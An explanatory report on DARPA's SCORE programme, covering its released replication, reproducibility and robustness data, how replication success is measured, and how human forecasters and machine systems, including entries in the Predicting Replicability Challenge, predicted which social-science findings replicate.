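# The legacy of DARPA SCORE: its datasets, the research built on them, and AI evaluation of published findings

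## What SCORE was and what data it released

Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. It began in 2019 and tested whether people and computer programs could judge how reliable published findings in the social and behavioural sciences are. To check those judgements, researchers re-ran published analyses and repeated studies in fields from economics to education. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. The main results came out in April 2026 as three papers in *Nature* and several preprints, together with most of the underlying data.

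### Purpose and organisation

The Department of Defense uses social and behavioural research to design plans, guide investments and model how people act. DARPA's *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (2018), the call for proposals that opened the programme, stated that published findings varied widely in how well they survived independent checks, and that existing ways of estimating their reliability were slow and opaque. An official could rely on a weak finding or dismiss a strong one. DARPA wanted software that would attach a confidence score to each claim. In the later SCORE work, this score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the claim will replicate. Adam Russell, the programme manager who had the idea, pictured a kind of credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026).

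The call required this software to match the best human expert methods, explain its scores and update them when new signals arrived, such as a retraction or a failed replication of a similar claim. Applicants for the data work also had to propose tests of whether the algorithms could detect attempts to game them.

DARPA divided the work into data, experts and algorithms, and barred any organisation from working in more than one area, so the team that produced the correct answers could not also compete to predict them. The Center for Open Science (COS), a US non-profit that promotes transparent research, took on the data work, collecting the claims and coordinating the replications and reproductions. *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (COS, 2019) put the potential value of COS's three-year agreement at more than $7.6 million.

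The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne gathered human forecasts through structured group discussion, and Replication Markets gathered them through markets in which participants traded on whether claims would replicate. Teams at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies built the machine forecasters. These systems predate the public use of large language models. Brian Nosek, the executive director of COS, told Brown (2026, *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*) that they were the leading edge of 2019 and included knowledge graphs, a market of trading bots and programs that parsed the text of papers. The Metascience Lab at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest ran the robustness checks.

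### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

SCORE checked claims in three ways, and one claim from its dataset can illustrate all three. A paper reported that young survey respondents with higher fertility expectations (expectations about having children) were less likely to enroll in a four-year college. The checks described here are illustrations, not the ones SCORE's analysts carried out.

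- Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. An analyst takes the paper's own survey data, fits the model that the paper describes and compares the coefficient with the printed one.
- Robustness means getting the same conclusion from the same data with other reasonable analyses. A second analyst keeps the survey data but adds family income to the model, or groups the answers about children differently, and looks at whether the negative association remains.
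- Replicability means getting a consistent result when someone tests the same question with new data. A researcher looks for the association in a survey of other young people.

A claim can pass one check and fail another. For example, a coefficient might reproduce exactly but still reflect a chance pattern in the original sample.

DARPA's call defined replicability as rerunning a study "as similarly as possible with a new sample". The teams that ran the replications used a looser definition. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) counts any test of the same question on independent evidence, including existing data that the original study had not used. It also allows changes of method that make for a better test. One example it gives is a 2009 study of US political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication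 could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on which feature of the stimulus matters to the claim. A "replication" in the SCORE data therefore relies on a judgement about what the original claim was, which reviewers examined in advance.

### From 30,000 papers to 274 tested claims

The Center for Open Science (COS) began with a pool of papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. COS put the pool at about 30,000 papers, while Miske, Abatayo and colleagues report more than 27,000 in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. Researchers chose the journals by informal review and nomination, looking for well-regarded ones that published enough quantitative work and together covered the range of fields.

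In the programme's first phase, coders aimed to take five papers per journal per year. A paper qualified if it reported a statistical test on human or social data, and if a statistically significant result supported a claim in its abstract. If a paper did not qualify, the coders drew another from the same journal and year. They collected 3,000 papers this way and selected one statistical finding from each, the focal claim, for checking. A second phase brought the total to 3,900 papers.

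Of these, 1,500 became eligible for replication: a random 600 from the first phase and all 900 from the second. For 1,300 of the eligible papers, replicators had one focal claim to test. For the other 200, coders went back and extracted all 3,066 main claims, significant or not. COS chose those 200 non-randomly, favouring papers that teams had already tried to replicate or reproduce, then papers that looked feasible, and adjusted somewhat to keep the fields in proportion.

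COS then looked for research teams with the right expertise. Each team sent its study design to an independent editor and reviewers, including an author of the original paper if one agreed. The team then publicly registered the approved plan before doing the study. A replication counted as started once the team began drafting that registration. Teams started replications of 198 papers and completed them for 164. The completed work consists of 296 attempts to replicate 274 distinct claims. These totals exclude 27 "hybrid" replications, which added new data to the original data and so were not independent of the original studies.

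The other checks used smaller sets of papers. Miske and colleagues looked for data and code for the 600 first-phase papers and tested reproducibility where they could obtain data. The robustness study covered 100 papers.

Descriptions of SCORE give some of these counts in different units. Most count the 3,900 as papers, but an overview page from the Center for Open Science (COS) counts them as "claims evaluated". Both are correct if each paper contributes its one focal claim. *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (Errington and Tyner, 2022) reported 7,066 manually extracted claims. That figure is very probably the sum of the 3,900 focal claims, the 3,066 claims from the 200 more fully coded papers, and 100 from a separate set of COVID-19 preprints, since these add up to exactly 7,066. The preprints are the subject of *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19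 preprints* (2025). The 2019 launch announcement promised a database of about 30,000 claims, but COS later described a pool of about that many papers. Users of the data can expect thousands of extracted claims and 274 claims with a replication outcome (the recorded success or failure of a replication).

### What a claim record contains

In 2025 COS opened a public competition to predict SCORE's replication outcomes, and Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) printed some of the records that contestants received. Each came with bibliographic details of the article. The record for the college enrolment claim looks like this:

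| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim text | A passage from the paper, including the finding that "fertility expectations were negatively associated with 4-year college enrollment", with the matching table entry: coefficient −0.11, standard error 0.03, p below .01 |
| Effect value | 0.89 |
| Effect type | Relative risk ratio |
| p-value | .0002 |
| p-value type | Exact |
| p-value tails | Two-tailed |

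A relative risk ratio of 0.89 means that a one-unit rise in fertility expectations multiplies the likelihood of four-year enrolment, relative to a reference outcome, by 0.89. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no association. The paper reported only that it was below .01. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives about −3.67, which corresponds to the more exact p-value of .0002. COS said that the statistics it supplied were either reported or recomputed.

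Other records have gaps. One, on how economic conditions relate to the framing of the European Union, has no effect value, a p-value known only to be below .001 and no information on whether the test was one-tailed or two-tailed. The effect types also differ, so an effect of 0.89 in one record and 0.11 in another may not be comparable. Tyner and colleagues were able to convert both the original and replication effects to a common scale, the correlation coefficient Pearson's r, for 249 of the 274 claims. A forecasting program that relies on effect sizes has to make similar conversions and handle missing data.

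The record did not include the replication outcome. COS withheld outcomes during the first round of the competition, then released the outcomes for first-round claims as training material for the second round.

### What a user can obtain today

The data are on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free online repository maintained by the Center for Open Science (COS). The COS page *SCORE*, which describes the programme's process, links to a repository for the whole programme and to a searchable registry with hundreds of registrations for individual replication and reproduction studies. The registry is the place to start for finding exactly what a team planned to do for a given claim.

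The *Nature* papers on reproducibility and replicability each have two repositories: a "living" one that receives corrections and additions, and a frozen copy of the files from publication. A benchmark meant to be repeated should use the frozen copy, or at least record the date of the living version it used. Both papers also come with a package that regenerates their statistics, figures and tables from the data. The repositories include documentation for attempts that teams never completed, so users can study which attempts went unfinished.

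Some of the documentation uses the internal names "Annotation" for the 3,000 first-phase papers, "Evidence" for the 600 drawn from them and "Bushel" for the 200 with all their main claims extracted, as Miske and colleagues explain. The fullest account of the programme's design and of how coders extracted claims is in the supporting information of *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a preprint that compares the different measures. *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (Alipourfard, Arendt and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier overview.

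*repliCATS-SCORE* contains human forecasts for 4,000 published claims and a pilot of 25 more. It includes each participant's judgements over two rounds, the group scores from 38 ways of combining them, and participants' written reasons. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the repliCATS forecasts with those of Replication Markets on 3,000 papers, and has its own data and code. A smaller dataset, *Data from: Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (2020), contains forecasts that volunteers made in August 2019 about SCORE's replication rates.

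The machine forecasts are harder to find. The Center for Open Science's list of outputs links to data and code for the human forecasts, but only to a preprint for the machine forecasts. That preprint's supporting information describes the methods. The preprint on credibility measures correlates machine predictions with replication outcomes, so the data released with it are probably the better place to look.

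The repositories exclude proprietary and protected data, as well as some existing datasets that analysts could not confirm they had permission to share. Tyner and colleagues invite readers to ask the authors whether more can be released. The licence terms for the released data are less clear. The COS website carries a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, but that notice covers the site, and the data statements in the replicability and reproducibility papers name no licence for the data. COS asked each team to state its own sharing permissions on its OSF project, so terms may differ between studies.

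### Selection effects

Random sampling kept the fields in proportion through the selection of the 1,500 eligible papers. After that, a paper entered the dataset only if a team had the interest, skills, money and time to replicate it. The table uses counts from Tyner and colleagues to show each field's share of the papers at four stages. The last column gives the percentage of each field's eligible papers that teams finished replicating.

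| Field | Sampled (3,900) | Eligible (1,500) | Started (198) | Completed (164) | Completed, as % of eligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 19.6% | 19.6% | 23.2% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Economics | 17.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 9.4% |
| Education | 11.4% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Political science | 14.1% | 14.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 24.4% | 24.6% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 15.7% |
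| Sociology | 13.2% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 11.0% | 9.1% |

Psychology made up 24.4% of the sampled papers but 35.4% of those with completed replications. An eligible psychology paper was about twice as likely to have a replication outcome as one in education or political science. A model trained on these outcomes learns mostly from psychology and business papers, with only 13 papers from education and 15 from political science. Giving those papers more weight would restore the sample's proportions but make the model depend heavily on a few studies.

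Replication methods also differed by field. Replications in business and psychology mostly collected new data, while those in education and sociology mostly used existing datasets. A program that appears to have learned a pattern specific to sociology may therefore have learned one that applies to replications using existing data.

Reweighting by field would not correct for cost, because within every field, cheap and quick studies were easier to repeat than expensive ones. Nobody knows which way this biases the results. Tyner and colleagues note that resource-intensive research could plausibly be more replicable, less replicable or about the same. A score for a large field experiment or a study that follows people for decades is therefore partly an extrapolation.

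Many of the 274 claims come from the same paper as another claim, so they share authors, data and methods and are not independent examples. Political science contributes 45 claims from 15 papers, whereas business contributes 36 claims from 36 papers. A developer who splits the data at random by claim will put claims from the same paper in both the training set and the test set. Splitting by paper avoids this but leaves only 164 units.

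The reproducibility data are skewed differently, because analysts needed access to the original data or its sources. Miske and colleagues found that political science made up 14.1% of the first-phase sample but 27.3% of the papers with usable data, while education fell from 11.4% to 5.5%. The choice of claims for robustness testing depended partly on whether they had already been reproduced. Anyone who combines the three datasets to train one general measure of reliability is therefore mixing papers that were selected in different ways.

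All of the replicated claims were positive findings from quantitative papers. The dataset contains no attempts to replicate published null results and no qualitative research.

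## What the SCORE results show about published research

About half of the papers that SCORE teams retested with new data replicated. When analysts could get the data to rerun a published analysis, their results matched the published numbers exactly or closely for about three-quarters of papers. When independent analysts chose their own methods for the same data, about three-quarters of their analyses led to the original conclusion. These figures come from three *Nature* papers that examined different sets of studies, so they do not show that findings hold up better under new analyses than with new data.

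### Replicability

Tyner and colleagues' main criterion for a successful replication was a statistically significant result (p < .05) with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) replicated, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.2% to 60.9%. Because some papers contributed many claims, the team also weighted papers equally, so each claim from a paper with three tested claims counted as a third. On this count, 80.8 of 164 papers (49.3%) replicated. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

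Effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation (Pearson's r) was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation that two measures have in common, which is r squared, fell by 82.4%. The replication effect was smaller than the original in 80.3% of papers. If the original estimates had differed from the true values only through random error with no bias, about half of the replication effects would have been smaller.

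Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on 13 papers. Differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = .76), so the results give no basis for ranking the fields.

Replications with newly collected data succeeded about as often as those with existing data (47.8% and 51.4% of papers), but their effect sizes shrank more. The median fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data and from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. Tyner and colleagues suggest that some replications with existing data had less statistical power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real effect.

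### Reproducibility

The biggest obstacle to checking reproducibility was missing data. Miske and colleagues sought the data behind 600 papers, and the papers' authors provided it for 144 (24.0%). For 38 others, the researchers found the original sources and rebuilt the dataset. Analysts then tested 143 of these 182 papers. They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

"Precisely" means that every statistic the analysts checked matched the paper. "Approximately" allows effects to differ by up to 15% and p-values by up to .05. The p-value standard is fairly loose, since a published .04 could come out as .07, above the usual .05 threshold, and still pass.

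Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The first and last rows of the table come from the Center for Open Science's summary of the published results. The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose paper counts differ slightly.

| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
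| The authors' data, no code | 73% | 43% |
| A dataset rebuilt from its sources | 38% | 11% |

Turning a raw census file into a table of results takes many small decisions about whom to include and how to code each answer, and papers rarely describe them all. An analyst who rebuilds the dataset and guesses one of these decisions wrong will get a different number, so a low reproduction rate for rebuilt datasets does not mean that those papers contain more errors.

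Papers were reproduced more often when they came from journals that required data sharing. According to the manuscript, analysts precisely reproduced 70.5% of the tested papers from journals that required data sharing but not checking, compared with 40.3% from journals that required neither. Miske and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and any effect of the policies is hard to separate from differences between fields. Economics and political science had the highest reproduction rates, and 77.8% of the journals in those fields had at least one of these requirements in 2018, compared with 6.8% of the journals in other fields.

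If papers without data count as failures, the overall rate drops from about 72% to 17.5% in the manuscript's figures. The lower rate is the share of published results that an outsider could verify with the effort this team made. The higher rate is probably closer to the share of papers that report their results accurately, although researchers who share data may be more careful than those who do not.

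### Robustness

A reproducible result can still depend on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts received the data and one claim to test. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. They worked independently, and for each reanalysis they used whatever method they thought best and reported one main result.

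The team compared effect sizes in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Of the reanalyses with a usable effect size, 34% came within 0.05 of the original d, and 57% came within 0.20. The 0.05 margin is strict, since a difference that small would rarely matter in practice, but a margin of 0.20 is as large as many of the effects social scientists study.

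Analysts reproduced the original conclusions more often than the original numerical results. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. All analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34% of the claims, and more than half agreed for 80%.

Experiments were more robust than observational studies. All analysts backed the original conclusion for 47% of experimental claims and 27% of observational ones. This may be because random assignment leaves analysts fewer choices, since they have less need to decide which background variables to adjust for. Analysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference, though most rated themselves highly.

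The reanalyses also tended to produce smaller effects, with a median d of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original reports. Aczel and colleagues could not tell whether the original authors had favoured analyses that gave larger effects, the reanalysts had favoured ones that gave smaller effects, or both. The reanalysts had seen the published study, which could have drawn them towards its method, but some may have wanted to find something new. The 74% applies only to studies whose results the team had first been able to reproduce.

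Aczel and colleagues argue that preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis before seeing the data, would not solve this problem. It stops researchers from picking the most favourable analysis afterwards, but it does not make the chosen analysis better than the alternatives. They recommend that several analysts work on the same question, or that one team run many reasonable analyses and report them all.

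### Thirteen ways to count a success

The 49.3% replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table lists all thirteen rates, weighted by paper, several of which are calculated here from the published counts. A Bayes factor, used in three of the definitions, is a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predict the data.

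| Measure | The replication succeeds if | Papers replicated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-analysis | Original and replication data, pooled, show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | The effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | The pooled data give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59.0% |
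| Prediction interval | The new effect lies in the range expected given the uncertainty in both studies | 51.2% |
| Subjective interpretation | The replication team or project coordinators judge it a success | 51.2% |
| Replication Bayes factor | The new data fit the original effect better than no effect | 49.5% |
| Significance and pattern | The new result is significant and shows the original pattern | 49.3% |
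| Sceptical p-value | The new data conflict with the view of someone just sceptical enough to doubt the original | 48.6% |
| Correspondence test | The two effects differ by less than a set margin (unclear cases left out) | 44.8% |
| Sum of p-values | The two studies' p-values add up to less than a set limit | 42.0% |
| Original confidence interval | The new effect lies inside the original study's 95% interval | 38.6% |
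| Bayes factor | The new data alone give strong evidence of an effect | 35.5% |
| Replication confidence interval | The original effect lies inside the replication's 95% interval | 28.6% |

Part of the spread comes from missing information, which left the significance measure as the only one that could be applied to every paper. The correspondence test covered 108 of the 164. Most of the spread reflects real differences in what the measures test. Pooling gives the highest rate because it reuses data from the original study, which was selected for having a positive result. The confidence-interval measures give low rates because they count any clear difference in effect size as a failure, even when the replication found a larger effect.

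Two measures of replication success can disagree about the same replication. In an invented example using SCORE's median values, the original study has a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people, and the replication has a correlation of 0.10 in 545 people. The replication succeeds on significance and pattern because its p-value is about .02 and its correlation is in the same direction as the original. But it fails on the replication confidence interval, because its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 and excludes the original value of 0.25.

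Neither verdict is wrong, because the evidence suggests that an effect exists but is smaller than the original paper reported. That might satisfy a researcher testing whether a theory predicts the right direction, but not an official deciding whether a programme is worth its cost. The replication just passes a third test, falling within the prediction interval of about 0.09 to 0.39, mainly because the original study was too small to estimate the effect precisely.

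The subjective ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the significance measure. The raters in effect applied the same rule, so their judgements did not offer an independent way to settle such cases.

### Using a yes-or-no outcome as the correct answer

Anyone who scores forecasts against SCORE has to pick one of these definitions, and the choice affects which forecasters look accurate. A forecaster who gave every paper a 49% chance of replicating would almost exactly match the overall replication rate under significance and pattern. That forecast would be about 20 percentage points too high under the replication confidence interval and about 26 points too low under meta-analysis.

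The outcomes also contain chance error. In *Evaluation of replication success* (2026), van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, who had all co-written SCORE papers, used SCORE's sample sizes to calculate how often the measures would give the right verdict if the true effects were known. They concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a reliable verdict, especially when the true effect is zero or small.

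Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 in both studies and the replication has 556 participants, the median for SCORE claims. The replication then has about a 65% chance of finding a significant result in the right direction. The dataset would record roughly a third of such claims as failures even though the effects are real, and even a forecaster who knew they were real could not predict which ones would fail. Van Aert and colleagues found that the significance measure needed a replication sample of about 2,200 to perform well for effects this small.

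The opposite error is much rarer. When the true effect was zero in both studies, the significance measure recorded a success less than 5% of the time. A recorded success is therefore fairly good evidence that the replication found a real effect, but a failure could mean no effect, a small effect or bad luck. A model trained on these outcomes will partly learn to predict whether a claim's effect and sample were large enough for the effect to be detected.

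Van Aert and colleagues recommend combining the original study and its replication to estimate the size of the effect, instead of judging whether the replication succeeded. They did this for 225 of SCORE's claims, using methods that correct for the selection of statistically significant original results. The combined correlations averaged about 0.2, between the original average of 0.30 and the replication average of 0.15. With their preferred correction method, 72.9% of the pairs showed a significant effect, compared with the 55.1% of claims that replicated on the main measure. These methods assume that both studies measured the same true effect, which a replication is partly meant to test.

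A second analysis compared how well a zero, small, medium or large effect fitted each of 211 pairs. For 22.7% of them, the evidence did not clearly favour any of the four. A benchmark could use estimates like these to mark such cases as uncertain. If it keeps yes-or-no outcomes, its developers should at least name the measure and check whether the ranking of forecasters changes under a different measure.

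### Is the replication rate low?

The 49% replication rate is in line with earlier replication projects in these fields, where about half of well-powered attempts succeeded. Tyner and colleagues write that nobody knows the ideal rate. They say researchers who explore unlikely ideas should expect many false leads and an occasional important discovery, and a field in which everything replicated might be taking too few risks. A high rate may matter more, they say, for findings that guide policy.

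Some decline in effect sizes was inevitable because SCORE selected only positive results. Results selected for being significant include more overestimates than underestimates, so a fair replication will tend to find a smaller effect. This regression to the mean is one defence of the original studies. However, Tyner and colleagues checked the 200 more fully coded papers and found that 89.6% of their main claims were significant. SCORE's selection rule therefore excluded only about a tenth of published claims and can explain only part of the drop.

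That reply does not rule out selection at an earlier stage. If authors and journals mostly leave out non-significant results, published effects will already be too large before anyone samples them. Regression to the mean would then explain much of the decline, but readers who took the published effects at face value would still overestimate the true ones.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the failed replications. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Average power was lower, at 97.3% for replications with new data and 86.8% for those with existing data. If every published effect size had been correct, roughly nine in ten papers should have replicated. Low power can explain many of the failures only if the true effects are much smaller than the published ones.

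A replication may have tested something different from the original study, and this is the hardest objection to settle. A change of country, decade or wording can matter in ways nobody foresaw. Tyner and colleagues accept this and say that a single failed replication does not show the original claim to be wrong. They also point out that each design was reviewed in advance and that teams used original materials where they could get them. These precautions make careless mismatches less likely but cannot rule out unknown ones. If a finding disappears after a change that the original paper gave no reason to think important, the original claim was probably too broad.

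Tyner and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". They also warn against reading too much into a successful replication, since both studies can share a faulty measure or hidden bias that leads them to the same wrong interpretation.

### How the checks relate to each other

According to the Center for Open Science, a preprint by Abatayo and 85 co-authors found that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related, and that broadly applicable shortcuts are therefore unlikely. This suggests that a cheap test, such as rerunning a paper's code, cannot stand in for an expensive replication.

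Some of that weakness may come from chance error in the replication outcomes, which would lower their correlation with any other indicator, even one closely tied to whether a finding is true. Even so, for now a reproducible result still needs a replication before anyone can treat it as replicable.

Eight leaders of the programme, including Brian Nosek, Balazs Aczel and Andrew Tyner, wrote a commentary on what the SCORE results mean for judging research. COS describes it as a case for rethinking how people assess credibility. According to the collection's summary, no single indicator captures how trustworthy a finding is. This fits poorly with DARPA's original aim of giving each claim one confidence score. Such a score can still estimate the chance of replication, but it should not replace assessments of reproducibility, robustness or the soundness of the study's design.

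### Influence on later work

The clearest documented use of the results so far is a reanalysis by van Aert and colleagues, published in September 2026, six months after the main papers. It used SCORE's public files to examine how large the claims' effects are, rather than whether the claims replicated.

The Replicability Project: Health Behavior, a later effort to repeat published studies of health behaviour, supplied outcomes for a round of the COS forecasting competition. This connects its data with SCORE's, but does not show that SCORE's findings influenced the health studies.

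More journals have adopted policies that the reproducibility results support, but this happened before the *Nature* papers appeared, so SCORE's published results did not cause the change. Miske and colleagues found that the share of their 62 journals requiring data sharing rose from 27.4% in 2018 to 51.6% by mid-2025, and the share running their own reproducibility checks before publication rose from 3.2% to 19.4%. Papers published under these rules may be easier to reproduce than the 2009–2018 papers in SCORE. Repeating the study with recent papers from the same journals would test that.

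## Predicting which findings will replicate

Human forecasters predicted SCORE's replication outcomes moderately well, but the programme's own machine systems did not. In a later public competition, teams that could train on SCORE outcomes beat chance, but did so less reliably when the test claims came from another project.

### How people and machines did in SCORE

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and 33 co-authors tested the human forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS against 37 high-powered replications. They treated Replication Markets prices as probabilities.

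Both methods had a median ROC-AUC of 0.76. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated has a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions, Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73% and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two claims out of 37. With so few claims, both figures are imprecise. For example, 27 correct out of 37 (73%) is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 85%. The Center for Open Science (COS) quotes 76% and 78% in its summary, but these are each method's best results rather than the medians.

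Another recent test of human forecasts was less encouraging. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). The researchers called this "only suggestive evidence" and concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its outcome.

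Expectations for machine predictions of replication were high when SCORE began. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, had trained statistical models on four replication projects in psychology and economics. The models reached 70% accuracy and an AUC of 0.77, about as good as prediction markets among researchers. However, the test used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some of the studies and predicts the rest, so the training and test studies came from the same few projects.

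SCORE funded three machine systems:

- Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, was a prediction market in which all the traders were programs. They learned from past replications and bought or sold according to a paper's features, and the final price was the confidence score.
- MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, linked claims, article features, and networks of co-authors and citations in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. According to MACRO-SCORE's *Scoring Scientific Research*, the plan was to feed these into probabilistic models that could explain their scores.
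- A+, from the company TwoSix Technologies, parsed the text of a paper and used the structure of its argument to make a prediction.

None of the systems worked well enough to use. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues designed them to predict experts' assessments. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026), they report that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate replicable from non-replicable claims. A program can produce about the right number of high and low scores and still assign them to the wrong claims.

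### The Brier score

The later competition ranked teams by Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, so confident mistakes raise a team's score sharply.

For forecasts sorted into groups with the same confidence score, the Brier score splits into three parts:

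Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its replication rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's replication rate and the overall rate, so it rises as the forecasts separate successes from failures. Uncertainty is the overall replication rate multiplied by the overall failure rate. It depends only on the claims and is highest, at 0.25, when half of them replicate.

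Someone who always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, because every forecast misses by 0.5 whatever happens. This is the baseline that COS used.

Relying on an old replication rate can be enough to make a forecaster do worse than the baseline of always answering 0.5. Suppose a forecaster has learned from earlier studies that 55% of claims replicate and gives 0.55 every time, but only 46% of the new claims replicate. Uncertainty is 0.46 × 0.54, or 0.2484. Resolution is zero because all the forecasts are the same. Calibration error is (0.55 − 0.46)², or 0.0081. The total is about 0.257, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.25.

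### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science (COS) launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge in 2025 and ran it over three rounds. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, LLM agents (language models that use tools over many steps) and older machine learning. COS gave teams access to the published papers and supplied training data from a database of earlier replications, starting with 300 curated outcomes. Each team could submit up to three sets of confidence scores per round, and only its best set counted.

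| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

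In Round 1, every team did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which score about 0.33 on average, but none did better than predicting 0.5 for every claim. Claims replicated about half the time whether teams had rated them likely or unlikely to replicate.

The Center for Open Science (COS) then released the Round 1 outcomes as training data. Eight teams returned for Round 2, seven new ones joined, and every team's best set of predictions beat the baseline. In its preprint on the first two rounds, COS reports that the median AUC rose from .53 to .66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Predicting that every Round 2 claim would replicate would have been right 55% of the time, about eight percentage points below the median accuracy. COS also describes the best models as matching or beating earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on which claims are compared.

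The remaining errors were mostly on failed replications. Scores centred near 0.6 for claims that replicated and still centred around 0.5 for claims that failed. The Center for Open Science concluded that the scores for failed claims were too high. Its target for practical use was for models to score below 0.20 consistently.

That target is demanding but reasonable. If half of the claims replicate, a forecaster could score about 0.20 by dividing them into two equal groups, with replication rates of 72% and 28%, and giving those percentages as forecasts. In Round 2, replication rates differed by that much only between the fifth of claims the teams rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest. No forecaster could get close to zero, because some replications of real effects fail by chance, as the calculations in *Evaluation of replication success* imply.

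Round 3 was further from the target. The Center for Open Science announced in August 2026 that 8 of 15 teams had beaten 0.25, but that scores varied widely and several were much worse. Claims given high predicted chances of replicating still replicated more often than claims given low ones, but those given the very highest replicated far less often than predicted.

The competition's rules require teams to publish their confidence scores and describe their methods after it ends. COS also promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own machine forecasts. As of early December 2026, neither the winning methods nor that analysis appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the best entries used language models to analyze the papers or relied on simple data such as sample sizes and p-values.

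### Did the teams learn about replication or about SCORE?

The jump in Round 2 came right after teams received 132 SCORE outcomes, and the results got worse when the test claims came from elsewhere. The programs seem to have adapted to SCORE's data. They may have learned its overall replication rate, or patterns that depend on how SCORE's teams chose and ran the replications.

Overlap between the rounds could also have helped teams in Round 2. The first two rounds used 262 claims, close to SCORE's full set of 274, which came from only 164 papers. Unless COS kept all the claims from each paper in the same round, some teams had training outcomes from papers they were tested on. Anyone with the claim lists could check whether this helped by rescoring the Round 2 forecasts without those papers. Copying the answers is a less likely explanation, because teams submitted their Round 2 scores in January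 2026, before SCORE's outcomes came out in April.

The best evidence for real learning is the Round 3 gap in replication rates between the claims forecast as most and least likely to replicate. The gap between the top and bottom fifths was 32 percentage points, down from 45 in Round 2 but far above the 4 in Round 1. A program that had only memorised features of SCORE should not have produced this gap on health behaviour studies. However, each fifth contained only about eight of the 41 claims, and all 15 teams scored the same claims, so the Round 3 rates of 61% and 29% rest on few independent results. Language models also improved during the competition, so some of the gain may have come from better models rather than from the added training data.

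COS suggests that teams may have anchored their Round 3 forecasts on the higher replication rates of earlier rounds. In the worked example above, forecasting 55% instead of 46% raises the Brier score by only about 0.008, which could put a team just over the threshold but would not explain the worst results. Overconfidence raises the score much more. If a team forecasts 0.9 for each claim in a group and 61% of them replicate, its Brier score for that group is about 0.32. A forecast of 0.61 would have scored 0.24.

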